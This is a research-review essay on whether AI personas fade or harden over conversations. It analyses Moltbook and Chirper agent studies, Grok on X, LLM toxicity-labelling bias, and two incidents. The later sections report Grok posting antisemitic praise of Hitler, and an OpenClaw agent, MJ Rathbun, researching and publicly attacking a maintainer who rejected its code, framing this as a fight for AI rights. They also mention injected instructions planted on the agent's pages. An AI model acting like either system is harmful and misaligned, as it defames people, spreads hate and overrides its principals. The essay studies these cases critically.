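Personas assigned by an operator most often fade over a long conversation. This happened in both small and large models, and fastest in small models answering practical requests. A model's default persona depends more on the subject and the particular model than on the number of turns, and newer models are not consistently more stable. The models of autumn 2025 usually gave way when a user kept attacking their stance. Some models released since then hold out longer, though this is not entrenchment when the stance is correct.

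None of these studies found that a persona or stance hardened over a conversation. This is some evidence that personas don't harden, since the Assistant Axis can measure movement in either direction. It says little about stances, because Sokol and colleagues recorded only whether a model kept its position, not whether it became more confident or hostile in defending it. The best evidence of hardening over several turns is still the rising bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, where the instructions told models to argue that they were winning. An operator who tells a bot never to back down gives it much the same task.

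## What AI agents do on public platforms

Unlike the models in those long conversations, agents on public platforms have an audience, and there are records of millions of their messages. But researchers can only observe these platforms, so they can rarely tell why an agent changed or stayed the same.

The largest records come from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and communities for particular subjects. Only agents are supposed to post, while people read. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains how an agent takes part. Its owner adds Moltbook's instructions to OpenClaw, a program that runs the agent on the owner's computer. At regular intervals (every 30 minutes from 5 February), the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting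 or posting. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for looking at replies to the agent's own posts, so many agents may never have had other agents' reactions in their context.

### Whether agents follow the votes

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity by 148,000 Moltbook agents and concluded that agents respond strongly to upvotes. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its highest-scoring one, and took a share above half as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active. The share averaged about 60 per cent for agents with the most karma (the platform's running total of approval) and about 35 per cent for agents with little.

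If votes had no effect, an agent's best post would be equally likely to be any of its n posts, and the expected share of posts after it would be (n − 1) / 2n. That is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 45 per cent for one with ten, so the 35 per cent figure is about what chance would produce in agents that posted three times.

The 60 per cent figure is above chance, but timing could explain it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90 to 32 per cent around 5 February, as the number of posts surged. If votes became scarcer too, an agent's highest-voted post would tend to be an early one, and most of its posts would come later whether or not the votes had encouraged the agent.

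Feng and colleagues also report that agents drift from their declared personas after a success. They converted each agent's profile description and posts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the two were. The average similarity was 0.345 before the highest-scoring post and 0.256 after it, and it fell for 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents tested. But similarity also fell during agents' first week on the platform, from 0.509 to 0.476, so comparing posts before and after any date would probably show some decline.

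Spam may account for more of the apparent drift from personas. About 57 per cent of the posts in the dataset were machine-readable commands for minting a digital token, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Feng and colleagues do not report excluding these posts from the persona test. An agent that began minting tokens after its best post would appear to drift from its persona, however many votes it had received.

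The agents may also have had little persona to lose. When Feng and colleagues compared posts and comments with the profiles of random agents, 5 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.698. Only 5.8 per cent of posts scored that high against their own author's profile, barely more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Profiles are often generic taglines, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 per cent describe the agent in terms of AI or technology. An agent's working persona depends more on its owner's private instructions, which the public data don't include.

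Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached the opposite conclusion about votes. They tested whether an agent's posts become more like its own successful ones. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten, and picked out the top and bottom 30 per cent by score. They then measured how the next block moved relative to each group:

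net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts

Distance is 1 minus the similarity of the embeddings. In an invented example, an agent's distance from its low-scoring posts rises from 0.40 to 0.42, and its distance from its high-scoring posts falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07, so the agent has moved in the direction voters favoured.

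For a baseline, Li and colleagues shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. The real values centred on zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones. Commenting on a post had no detectable effect either. An agent's next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 were.

The shuffle keeps an agent's posts and their timing and removes only their link with the votes, a control that *MoltNet* lacks. But the test could easily miss a small effect. More than half of all Moltbook posts received no upvotes, so the "high-scoring" posts in a block may often have beaten the others by a single vote or not at all. Li and colleagues also judge the result by how far the two distributions overlap and give no margin of error. Likes and shares had only a small effect on people's outrage on Twitter, and this comparison would make an effect of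 that size hard to detect.

The two studies reach conflicting conclusions, but their measurements are compatible, because an agent can post more and move away from its profile without moving toward the posts that earned it votes. The datasets also differ. Li and colleagues removed posts repeated more than 1,000 times, and their data ends on 8 February, the day before the flood of token commands. Their result is the better guide because it has a control, and they found no sign that votes steered what agents wrote in Moltbook's first two weeks. Neither study shows how agents would respond if votes were certain to be in their context.

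Li and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts and found that the most active agents changed least. Chance affects an average of many posts less than an average of a few, so active agents would appear more stable even if their earlier posts had no influence on them. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that a persona hardens through repetition.

### Why quarrels rarely start

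An agent can dig in or give way only if somebody disagrees with it and it replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to 9 March, found that this seldom happened. About 60 per cent of posts received no comment. In 85.6 per cent of the threads that did have comments, every comment answered the original post and none answered another comment. The original author was absent from 91.4 per cent of these threads. (The paper presents this as a share of authors, but the count is of threads.)

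The 85.6 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because Moltbook's interface omitted some replies in deep threads and the researchers re-collected only 7,243 of the busiest posts in full. Still, most threads clearly contained no exchange in which an author could defend a position.

The checklist may explain why authors are so often missing from the threads under their own posts, but the evidence is weak so far. Around 1 March, Moltbook made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority on the checklist. Authors took part in 13.1 per cent of threads before the change and 12.7 per cent after it. The later figure covers only four days, so the instruction may not have had time to take effect.

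Open disagreement was rarer still. A classifier trained on human debates and social media conversations labelled only 0.01 per cent of the relations between messages as conflicts. This rate is so low that the classifier may not detect the way agents disagree. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, nevertheless found little engagement with political propaganda, where one might expect an argument. A model labelled about 1 per cent of 673,127 posts as political propaganda, and 69 per cent of the comments under those posts were neither political nor propaganda.

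Of 347 agents that had posted political propaganda at least twice, all in one community, 71 mostly restated the same message. The propaganda met little opposition, so this repetition probably wasn't a response to critics. Their owners' instructions are a likelier cause.

When hostility did appear, more tended to follow. Feng and colleagues had a model label comments as hostile if they insulted or attacked someone. Hostile comments made up 13.7 per cent of those under hostile posts and 3.6 per cent of those under other posts. When a thread's first comment was hostile, 25.9 per cent of the replies to it were also hostile, compared with 11.1 per cent when it was not. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, although most hostile comments got no reply and most of the replies to the rest were neutral.

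This pattern could appear even if agents did not make one another hostile. A provocative subject could make both the post and the comments hostile. The same account could also have written several of the hostile comments, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found 58,747 threads in which one agent other than the post's author had commented at least five times. Ten accounts wrote a fifth of the content the researchers classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

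### When another agent objects

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after an objection to a comment. They matched five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar subjects, such as philosophy, and used Reddit comments from before language models were common. They used a list of phrases, such as "source?" and "that's wrong", to identify challenges to earlier comments. They counted a response as a repair if it tried to resolve the objection by clarifying, correcting, apologising or providing evidence.

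| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that received any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges after which the author returned and made a substantive repair | 34.4% | 0.4% |

A check with a language model found that only 22 per cent of the comments flagged as challenges on Moltbook were genuine, compared with 66 per cent on Reddit. After correcting for this, Zhang and colleagues estimate that challenges were about 11 times as likely to get a reply on Reddit as on Moltbook, down from 33 times before the correction. The difference remained when they used only the first six months of each Reddit community, so Moltbook being new doesn't explain it.

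Much of the difference reflects a general lack of conversation on Moltbook rather than a particular reluctance to face criticism. Authors there hardly ever returned after a reply, whether it was a challenge or an ordinary one. Even on Reddit, authors returned only 6.1 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an ordinary reply at a similar depth. Only about a dozen Moltbook authors returned after a challenge, though they often made a substantive repair.

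Zhang and colleagues tested four models to find out whether models are unable to respond or don't get the chance. They gave each model a human-written claim, presented it as the model's own post, and said that somebody had replied. They varied whether the model could read the objection and whether it received a notice that another user had replied to its post. They checked whether the model's answer contained a phrase such as "fair point", "sorry" or "to clarify". The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of such answers, across three settings for how random the model's output is.

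| Model | Effect of seeing the objection | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +33 to +42 | −7 to −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +34 to +36 | +25 to +34 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +7 to +12 | +14 to +20 |
| GPT-5.4 | +32 to +34 | +4 |

Seeing the objection had a larger effect than the notice in every model except gpt-oss-20B. Extra text alone was not enough to produce this effect. GPT-5.4 used one of the phrases in 40.9 per cent of its answers when it saw the objection, 7.3 per cent when it saw a neutral comment of the same length, and 7.8 per cent when it saw neither. The direction of the effect is expected, since a model is unlikely to concede a point it hasn't read. An agent's silence on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of stubbornness, because the same kind of model often responds to criticism it is shown.

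The experiment can't show whether a visible objection makes a model dig in. "To clarify" may introduce a firmer defence of the claim, and a repair that provides evidence may leave the stance unchanged. The experiment also didn't vary the quality of the objections, so a concession could be either a sensible correction or capitulation.

### Toxic posts on Chirper

Chirper.ai, an older social network for agents, provides some of what Moltbook's checklist left out. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions and can retrieve posts that mention it. Most also have a "backstory", a description that sets their persona. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

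About 31 per cent of the agents had written at least one post that an automated tool scored as toxic. For each of these agents, Hashemi and Macy compared the total likes, views and comments on its toxic and non-toxic posts. Four in five got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the rest got far more on their toxic ones.

So most of these agents would not have gained attention by becoming more toxic, though a minority would have. Hashemi and Macy did not test whether agents wrote more toxic posts after earlier ones had drawn attention, so we don't know whether that minority responded to the incentive. Their engagement score also combines approval with views and possibly angry comments, so it isn't comparable to the likes that rewarded outrage in the experiments on people.

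Agents that had posted something toxic were not firmly committed to repeating it. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again. Those that first had to consider the harm it might do were 43 per cent less willing. The study measured what the agents said they would do, not what they later posted.

Over time, agents' posts became less like their backstories and more like the posts of the agents they were connected to. Social influence could explain this, but a change in style across the whole network would also make connected agents more alike. Such a change is plausible, since the agents' posts became easier for a detection program to identify as machine-written over the year. A trained classifier could still predict from an agent's backstory alone whether its posts were positive or negative about humans, with an accuracy score of 80 out of 100.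 Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score only to 83.

### Grok in disputes on X

On X, people start exchanges with Grok by tagging it in a reply, which sends their message to the model. Grok is therefore much more likely than a Moltbook agent to face an objection. In the last week of August 2025, users called on it more than 7.1 million times. Mei and colleagues, whose study appeared at the social media conference ICWSM in 2026, began collecting about 500 exchanges a day in mid-August 2025, roughly a month after Grok's antisemitic posts.

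Grok answered about 62 per cent of requests. X also limited how often people without a paid account could use it, so when Grok fails to answer a critic, a usage limit may be the reason.

About half of the requests to Grok were for information, and 21.7 per cent were for fact-checking. Requests for opinions or advice made up 12.8 per cent, and creative requests 12.4 per cent. Fact-checking requests were more common deep in threads, where people may already be arguing.

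Mei and colleagues also sorted the exchanges into ten social roles. Grok most often acted as a source of information, but three of the roles involve disputes. As a "truth arbiter", it settles a question that several users contest. As an "advocate", it supplies one user with arguments against another, and as an "adversary", it takes a position opposed to the user's. The roles Grok took on were related to users' interests, including their politics. Grok therefore regularly takes part in disputes on X, and other people bring it into many of them.

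Questions and disputes are hard to tell apart. The researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a user wanted information or material for an argument. The language model that sorted the requests by use also misclassified some debates with Grok as requests for information or fact-checking, which would make disputes look rarer than they are.

The study can't show whether Grok becomes firmer as a dispute goes on, because each exchange in the sample contains at most four posts: the one that opened the thread, the one the user was replying to, the user's request and Grok's reply. Grok may also count as an adversary simply because it gave a correct answer that the user disliked.

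### When labelling creates escalation

Researchers looking for escalation in longer threads have to score thousands of replies, and they increasingly use language models to do it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) showed that these scores can rise with depth even when the comments don't become more toxic. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments on news articles, each already rated by several people. They then compared how toxicity changed with each further level of reply in the model's labels and in the human ratings.

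The share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points per level according to Haiku's labels, or about 7 points over eight levels. According to the human ratings, it fell by 0.12 points per level, or about 1 point over the same range.

Haiku's ratings showed a false rise in toxicity as threads got deeper, mostly because of the word "you". Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12 per cent of those without a "you" and 51 per cent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent. People address each other more often deeper in a thread, so these errors are more common there. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

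All seven language models tested flagged comments containing "you" too often. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the false rise larger. Checking a model's overall agreement with human raters did not reveal the problem. When all seven models flagged the same share of comments as the raters did, the two Claude models agreed with the raters best but distorted the trend most.

Labelling models may also over-flag "you" in some studies of agents. Yue and Vance worked mainly with comments by people, and they did not find that Haiku made this mistake in conversations between people and chatbots. In *MoltNet*, however, the labelling model had to look for offensive language "directed toward someone else", which could lead to the same mistake. Even when the first comment was not hostile, the model labelled 11.1 per cent of replies as hostile, about three times the rate for comments under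 non-hostile posts. Conflict may have been more common deeper in the threads, but over-flagging "you" would produce the same difference.

The bias doesn't explain the apparent contagion as easily. In the news comments, a reply was 2.4 times as likely to be toxic when the comment it answered was toxic, according to the human ratings, but only 1.8 times as likely according to Haiku's labels.

More studies will soon depend on such labels, because Perspective, the Google tool that scored the Chirper posts and that most earlier research on toxic conversations used, closes at the end of 2026. Researchers who want to know whether a bot becomes more hostile can check the labels by having people rate a sample of its replies at every depth. Yue and Vance needed about 1,000 suitably chosen, human-rated comments to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

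### Unknown authors and missing experiments

On Moltbook, it is often unclear who or what wrote a post. Jose and colleagues warn that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis of posting times which found that people had started many of the platform's viral episodes. Simple scripts may produce other activity. Among the most active accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, one acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, far too fast for a model to read and answer each post. Only 1.5 per cent of profiles name the model behind the agent, so an apparent change in behaviour could also result from an owner switching models or rewriting the instructions.

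Even the size of the platform is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report about 7.9 million posts up to 17 February, six times as many as Zerhoudi and colleagues collected over a longer period.

None of the platform records comes from an experiment that randomly assigned agents to receive praise, criticism or silence. Agents that attract hostile replies may differ from the rest in their instructions, topics or models, and those differences could also determine how they respond. A researcher could avoid this problem by running identical agents on such a platform and randomly choosing which ones see the replies to their posts. Separately randomizing which agents see their own earlier posts would distinguish the audience effect from the self-commitment effect.

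## Two public incidents: Grok in July 2025 and MJ Rathbun in February 2026

Datasets of agents' posts rarely include the instructions behind them, but in two incidents some of the instructions later became public. xAI explained what had gone wrong with Grok in July 2025, and the owner of an agent called MJ Rathbun published its persona file after the agent attacked a software developer in February 2026. In both incidents, instructions written before anyone objected probably explain more of what happened than the bot's apparent hardening under criticism.

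### Grok from 4 to 15 July 2025

The chronology below draws on NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), and xAI's statements as Engadget and Willison quoted them. Times are US Eastern.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Elon Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
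| 6 July | xAI adds lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims to Grok's system prompt |
| 8 July, about 2 a.m. | A code update goes live that, according to xAI, brings back old instructions |
| 8 July, daytime | Grok posts antisemitic remarks, praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
| 8 July, about 6 p.m. | Grok condemns Nazism, at about the time when xAI disables the bot |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant", and xAI releases Grok 4 |
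| 11 July | xAI apologises and blames the old instructions |
| 15 July | xAI reports that Grok 4 has found the "MechaHitler" meme through a web search |

The best-known exchanges began with an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which Czopek calls a troll account. It had described the children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp as future fascists. Grok identified a woman in a screenshot of a video as the account's owner, then added an antisemitic catchphrase about the surname. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied that the name was Jewish and listed offensive stereotypes. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the woman in it seems to have no connection with the account.

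Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, and other far-right users noticed. Under a post by Torba, someone asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler. When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. Elsewhere, neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

Grok's replies became more extreme, but so did the questions, and each question took the previous answer for granted. A model that simply went along with each question would escalate in the same way as one that adjusted its replies to stay consistent with its earlier posts. Asking Grok the last question in a new conversation, with the same instructions, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

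It is also unclear where Grok got the name "MechaHitler", which belongs to a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. NPR reports that Grok was calling itself by the name, while Czopek writes that it "proudly" embraced the term, which could mean that a user offered it first. Users then turned the name into a meme.

Grok's replies to its critics are the closest thing to digging in, but their defiant tone doesn't show that criticism had made Grok firmer. When users objected to its antisemitism, it used phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy." These phrases do little more than restate one of the instructions xAI later blamed, which was to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people. Grok was also often just as defiant in the everyday exchanges that Mei and colleagues sampled later.

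### xAI's explanation and the posts it leaves out

xAI says that it found the cause through ablations, tests in which engineers remove part of a system and see what changes. It identified three lines in the instructions. One was the line about speaking bluntly, another told Grok to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

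According to xAI, these lines made Grok set aside its core values to engage the user, and made it reinforce "previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. This wording doesn't make clear whether Grok was building on its own earlier replies. A leaning that users triggered is presumably Grok's own, so xAI could mean that a user provoked one bad reply and Grok built on it in the next. But the hate speech could have come from users or from Grok.

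The tests that xAI describes varied the base (B) by removing instructions, so they could not show whether Grok was following other users' posts (R) or its own earlier replies (O). To find out, xAI would have had to keep the instructions and delete either the posts or the replies. xAI also gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell whether a given instruction doubled the share of hateful replies or multiplied it by a hundred.

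A more serious objection is that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting, according to Engadget. The catchphrase about the surname seems to be an example, since users asked about it only after Grok had used it. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can't explain hateful replies to neutral posts, and neither can Musk's remark that Grok had been too eager to please. The line about not being afraid to offend could explain them, because it applied whatever the user had written.

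Grok's instructions had made it raise an unrelated subject before. In May 2025, it answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes by discussing a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

The lines from 6 July may also have contributed. NPR linked the posts to one of them, an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them, which xAI removed on 8 July. The worst posts appeared after that morning's code update, which fits xAI's account better. But both sets of instructions were in force then, and the posts could have resulted from their combination.

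None of the quoted instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from elsewhere. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such output was unsurprising from models trained on unfiltered internet text. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, pointed out to Czopek that Grok had trained partly on posts from X. The instructions probably made Grok more likely to produce material it had already learned.

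It is also hard to tell from the screenshots how often this happened. If traffic was similar to what Mei and colleagues reported for late August, one hateful reply in 10,000 would have meant about 60 a day, enough for a scandal.

### After the fix

When Grok returned, some users complained about the change and called for "MechaHitler" to come back. Grok refused, telling one user that xAI had fixed a bug that had made it an "unwitting echo" of extremist posts.

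These users gave Grok an easy opportunity to take up the persona again, and it didn't. This is evidence against the idea that its earlier posts had created a lasting commitment to the persona. The evidence isn't strong because, by xAI's account, the company had removed the old instructions and restructured the whole system. It had also released a new model that week.

Grok's explanations of its own behaviour don't help identify the cause. At different times, its account described the "MechaHitler" name as "pure satire", the posts as an error by an earlier version of the model, and the episode as a bug. The bug explanation repeats xAI's own, which Grok could have picked up from its instructions or a search. xAI's staff also publish statements through the same account, including the apology, so the model may not have written every post.

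### A meme as evidence of identity

The posts affected Grok again a few days later, when Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. According to xAI, it searched because it had no surname to give (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Publicity affected Grok 4 through search results, so nobody needed to tell the model that it had an audience. Because the original posts were public, people could copy and discuss them, and search engines could find both the posts and the discussion. The same words in a private conversation would have left much less for Grok 4 to find. An experiment that only adds or removes a notice saying "your replies are public" would not measure this effect.

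Czopek attributes the July posts to Grok 3, so Grok 4 was reading about the behaviour of a different model with the same name. This resembles Tice and Wallace's account of people adopting others' view of them, except that Grok 4 had no surname, so the search results supplied one without having to overcome an existing view.

xAI described a similar problem with stances. When users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

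xAI changed the system prompt to deal with both problems. It told Grok not to base its responses on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, later adding "even when asked". These instructions could stop Grok from finding the posts through search, but they don't keep accounts of the incident out of later models' training data.

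### MJ Rathbun's refusal, attack and apology

The second incident involved an agent running on OpenClaw, the program that many Moltbook agents also use. It called itself MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* dates the start of the dispute to 10 February 2026, when the agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent reported that its change cut the time for one operation by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

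Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the submission because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change, so that a newcomer could learn from it. Shambaugh (2026) adds that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth merging. His series of posts about the incident, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, examines what the agent did next and who was responsible.

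The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. In the post, it accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims that he disputed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026). Willison (2026) reported that the agent also linked to the post in a comment on the closed submission.

The agent published a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), dated 11 February. It described the first post as a "counterattack" and explained how the agent had prepared it. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speedup from him, and presented this as hypocrisy. The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for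 the rights of AI contributors.

Shambaugh replied on the closed submission. He called the attack wholly inappropriate and said it would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off on one and explained the project's policy. The agent then published an apology, though it left the attack online. Shambaugh's analysis of the agent's GitHub activity shows that it was active continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours in and the apology before the stretch ended.

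By 14 February, the agent was posting ordinary technical notes again, such as *Exploring OpenClaw Skills for Coding Workflows* (Rathbun, 2026). It also kept submitting code to other projects. Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and the GitHub account then became inactive.

### Who was behind the attack

The operator called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, check GitHub for mentions of its name and blog often about its work. The operator usually sent it only short messages, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology for any personal harm the "experiment" had caused.

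One sentence in the operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly meant "did not", because the statements before and after it are denials.

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his personal odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, in a style unlike the operator's, and it later apologised and attacked nobody else |
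| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send the agent messages throughout, and waited six days to come forward |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | This kind of attack had not happened before, and one study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity |

The speed and style of the posts are good evidence that a person didn't write them, but much weaker evidence that the operator gave no order, because an agent would write just as fast and in the same style after a one-line instruction to hit back. The same is true of the 59 hours of activity.

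To tell the first two explanations apart, Shambaugh has to rely more on what the operator and the agent said. The agent wrote in a later comment that it hadn't received guidance to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh warns against giving the comment much weight. His odds are reasonable as a personal judgment, but the public evidence doesn't firmly establish whether the agent acted alone or followed a short order.

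### The persona file

OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md that describes who they are. The default version includes the line "You're becoming someone". MJ Rathbun's version instead called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and commit to them. Another line began "Don't stand down" and told the agent not to let humans or AI bully or intimidate it.

Shambaugh can easily see how this file could lead to the attack, but he is also struck by how ordinary it is. It contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It includes an instruction to prefer "charm over cruelty", and its one firm rule is not to be an "asshole". The file fits the apology about as well as the attack, so it can't fully explain why one followed the other.

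The file ended with an invitation for the agent to update it. If the agent added "Don't stand down", it would have reread its own words as instructions at the start of each session. That would be a clear case of a persona reinforcing itself. If the operator wrote the line, the agent was following orders, like the executive in Barkett and colleagues' study whose loyalty came from the prompt.

The operator did not know when this line and another about free speech had entered the file. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", and the line about the programming god has "Your" for "You're". Language models rarely make such mistakes, so a person probably wrote both. "Don't stand down" contains no such error. Under the file's instructions, the agent also had to tell its user about any changes, and the operator doesn't mention receiving such a message. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely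 wrote several lines and the agent edited or added others. A version history would show who is right, and he asked for one before the operator came forward.

### Attack first, then retreat

MJ Rathbun's most extreme act was one of its first responses to a single refusal, whereas entrenchment should build up as an agent defends its position against repeated objections. By the agent's own account, it went from submitting the code to a "full-on public battle" within two hours. By then it had committed itself to little beyond the claim that its code was good, which Shambaugh had not disputed. This fits a combative persona that the agent already had and that the refusal brought out.

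The second post is better evidence that the agent's own words influenced it. The agent was still waiting to see whether Shambaugh would respond, so the post wasn't a reply to his criticism. Yet the agent was already describing its own behaviour as a war and planning a campaign. The attack in its first post could have supplied both the language and the premise. But the operator had told the agent to blog often about its work, which may be the only reason it wrote a second post, and the persona file could account for the tone. The file could also have changed how the agent responded to its first post, since a new system prompt reversed the usual effect of an earlier answer in one of Armstrong's models.

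If each hostile post had made the next one more likely, the agent should have continued the campaign. It apologised within days, went back to technical notes and, as far as Shambaugh knows, attacked nobody else. This counts against simple escalation, but there are several possible reasons for the retreat:

- The agent may have responded to the criticism on GitHub, which it had instructions to check. It may never have seen the support it received elsewhere. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.
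- The operator may have caused it. When the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it "you should act more professional".
- A different model may have written the apology. The operator switched between several models from different companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent did.
- The agent may have had little of the dispute in its context. Its persona file says that it starts each session "fresh" and relies on its files for memory, so it may have written the apology without most of the text that had led to the attack.

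Two readers commenting on Shambaugh's third post said that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Claude models refuse to continue. One of them also described many attempts to slip in new instructions. An agent that changes course after reading such text may be obeying a stranger, which neither "entrenchment" nor "capitulation" describes well.

The news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article with quotations he had never written. It later retracted the article and admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations. Shambaugh suspects that the tool invented them because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it. He had wondered what another agent would conclude if it searched for him. As with Grok's surname, the consequences of a public post depend partly on which systems read it later.

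### What a single case can establish

Grok praised the Nazis under instructions that did not ask for it, and MJ Rathbun, an agent with a fairly tame persona file, published a personal attack. These incidents prove that such behaviour is possible, but they don't show how often it occurs, since people heard about them because they were extreme. Nobody knows, for example, how many agents have had code refused and moved on.

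Maintainers face a growing number of these submissions. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that agents were flooding the most popular projects, and that maintainers of smaller ones feared they would be next. Axios also wrote that some agents respond badly to rejection, but its example was MJ Rathbun, so it doesn't add a second case.

A single case can't isolate a cause either, because every possible cause was present at once. xAI reran Grok with some instructions removed. Researchers could do something similar for MJ Rathbun, because the persona file, OpenClaw's default file and the matplotlib discussion are public. They could show several models the same refusal a few hundred times with each file, count the personal attacks, and repeat the test without the line "Don't stand down". To test self-commitment, they could ask the models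 for the second post with and without the first one in the context.
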